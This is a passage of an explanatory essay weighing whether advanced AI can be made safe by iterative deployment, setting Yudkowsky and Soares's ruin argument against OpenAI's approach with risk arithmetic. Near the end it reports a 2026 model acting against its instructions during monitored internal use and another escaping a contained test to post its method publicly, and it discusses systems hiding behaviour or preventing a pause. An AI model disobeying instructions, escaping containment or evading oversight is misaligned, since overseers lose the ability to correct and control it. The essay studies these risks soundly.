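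A mentor who acts provides more safety than one who only watches and intervenes. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent starts on it. Both kinds of mentor rely on past experience. A surgeon can guide a surgical robot because surgery has a long record of successes and failures, but no mentor has experience with a new kind of danger.

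### Whether developers can make advanced AI safe by trial

Disagreements about how to develop artificial intelligence (AI) are partly about what kind of trial it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person.) He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, develop the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that if superhuman AI were built, people would by default lose control of it.

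Engineers usually make machines safe by learning from failures, which works because the engineers survive to fix the problem. If the first AI system able to overpower people pursues a harmful goal, nobody will be able to correct it. All earlier tests will have been on systems without this ability, so they may not show how a system with it will behave.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, makes the opposite case. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break, which would make experience with weaker systems a poor guide. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers can make each one safer by learning from the last. It calls this iterative deployment and argues that releasing systems helps safety because laboratory tests and theory can't anticipate everything that happens in real use.

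The value of this learning depends on how much of it carries over to later systems. Suppose someone will inevitably build a later system with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If experience with the current system would cut this to 3 per cent, releasing the current system lowers the overall risk as long as its own risk is below about 2.1 per cent. If experience would cut it only to 4.9 per cent, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

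The dispute remains even if catastrophe is far from certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes that it is more than 98 per cent likely. That is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's confidence. But the highest acceptable risk in the ruin calculation was 11.8 per cent, even with unlimited rounds and no outside harm, so someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could still reject the trial. To defend the trial at that risk, they would have to argue that waiting is nearly as dangerous or that the benefits are much larger than in the example.

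Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, also argued that the company's post subtly favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence that it is an immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This standard would be reasonable for mistakes that the company could correct, but it is too lenient for irreversible ones, because a lack of evidence of danger is compatible with a risk well above the acceptable limit. Thirty safe releases of comparable systems would still be consistent with a risk of nearly 10 per cent in the next, and a more capable system may not be comparable.

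In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with several key assumptions in OpenAI's post on safety and alignment, but calls it a strong document if one accepts them. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that severe outcomes are possible, including "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only its outputs.

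OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the company's best evidence that such trials work. It describes a model that can work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI first used internally under monitoring. The model sometimes acted against its instructions in ways existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It observed no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

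OpenAI concludes that developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. A developer who refused to use the model until tests had revealed every problem would have missed these failures, which might have appeared later in a more capable system. The case for damming a small part of the valley first is similar.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that OpenAI learned from these failures only because it could notice them and stop the model. A system that could hide its behavior or prevent a pause would remove that opportunity, and success with correctable failures is little evidence about whether the first uncorrectable one will come with a warning. Isolation can also fail. In one supposedly contained test in 2026, the model got out of its restricted environment and posted its results on a public website, where other people copied its method before OpenAI could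 take the post down.

OpenAI could answer that this escape did little harm and led to better safeguards, and that iterative deployment is meant to provide warnings through small failures like this one. That answer is convincing if dangerous abilities develop gradually and control fails in small ways before it fails completely. If those abilities can appear between one system and the next, developers could correct many small failures and then face one that nobody can correct. The 2026 failures also happened during internal use, so keeping a model from the public doesn't avoid the trial, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider building the system at all to be the dangerous step.
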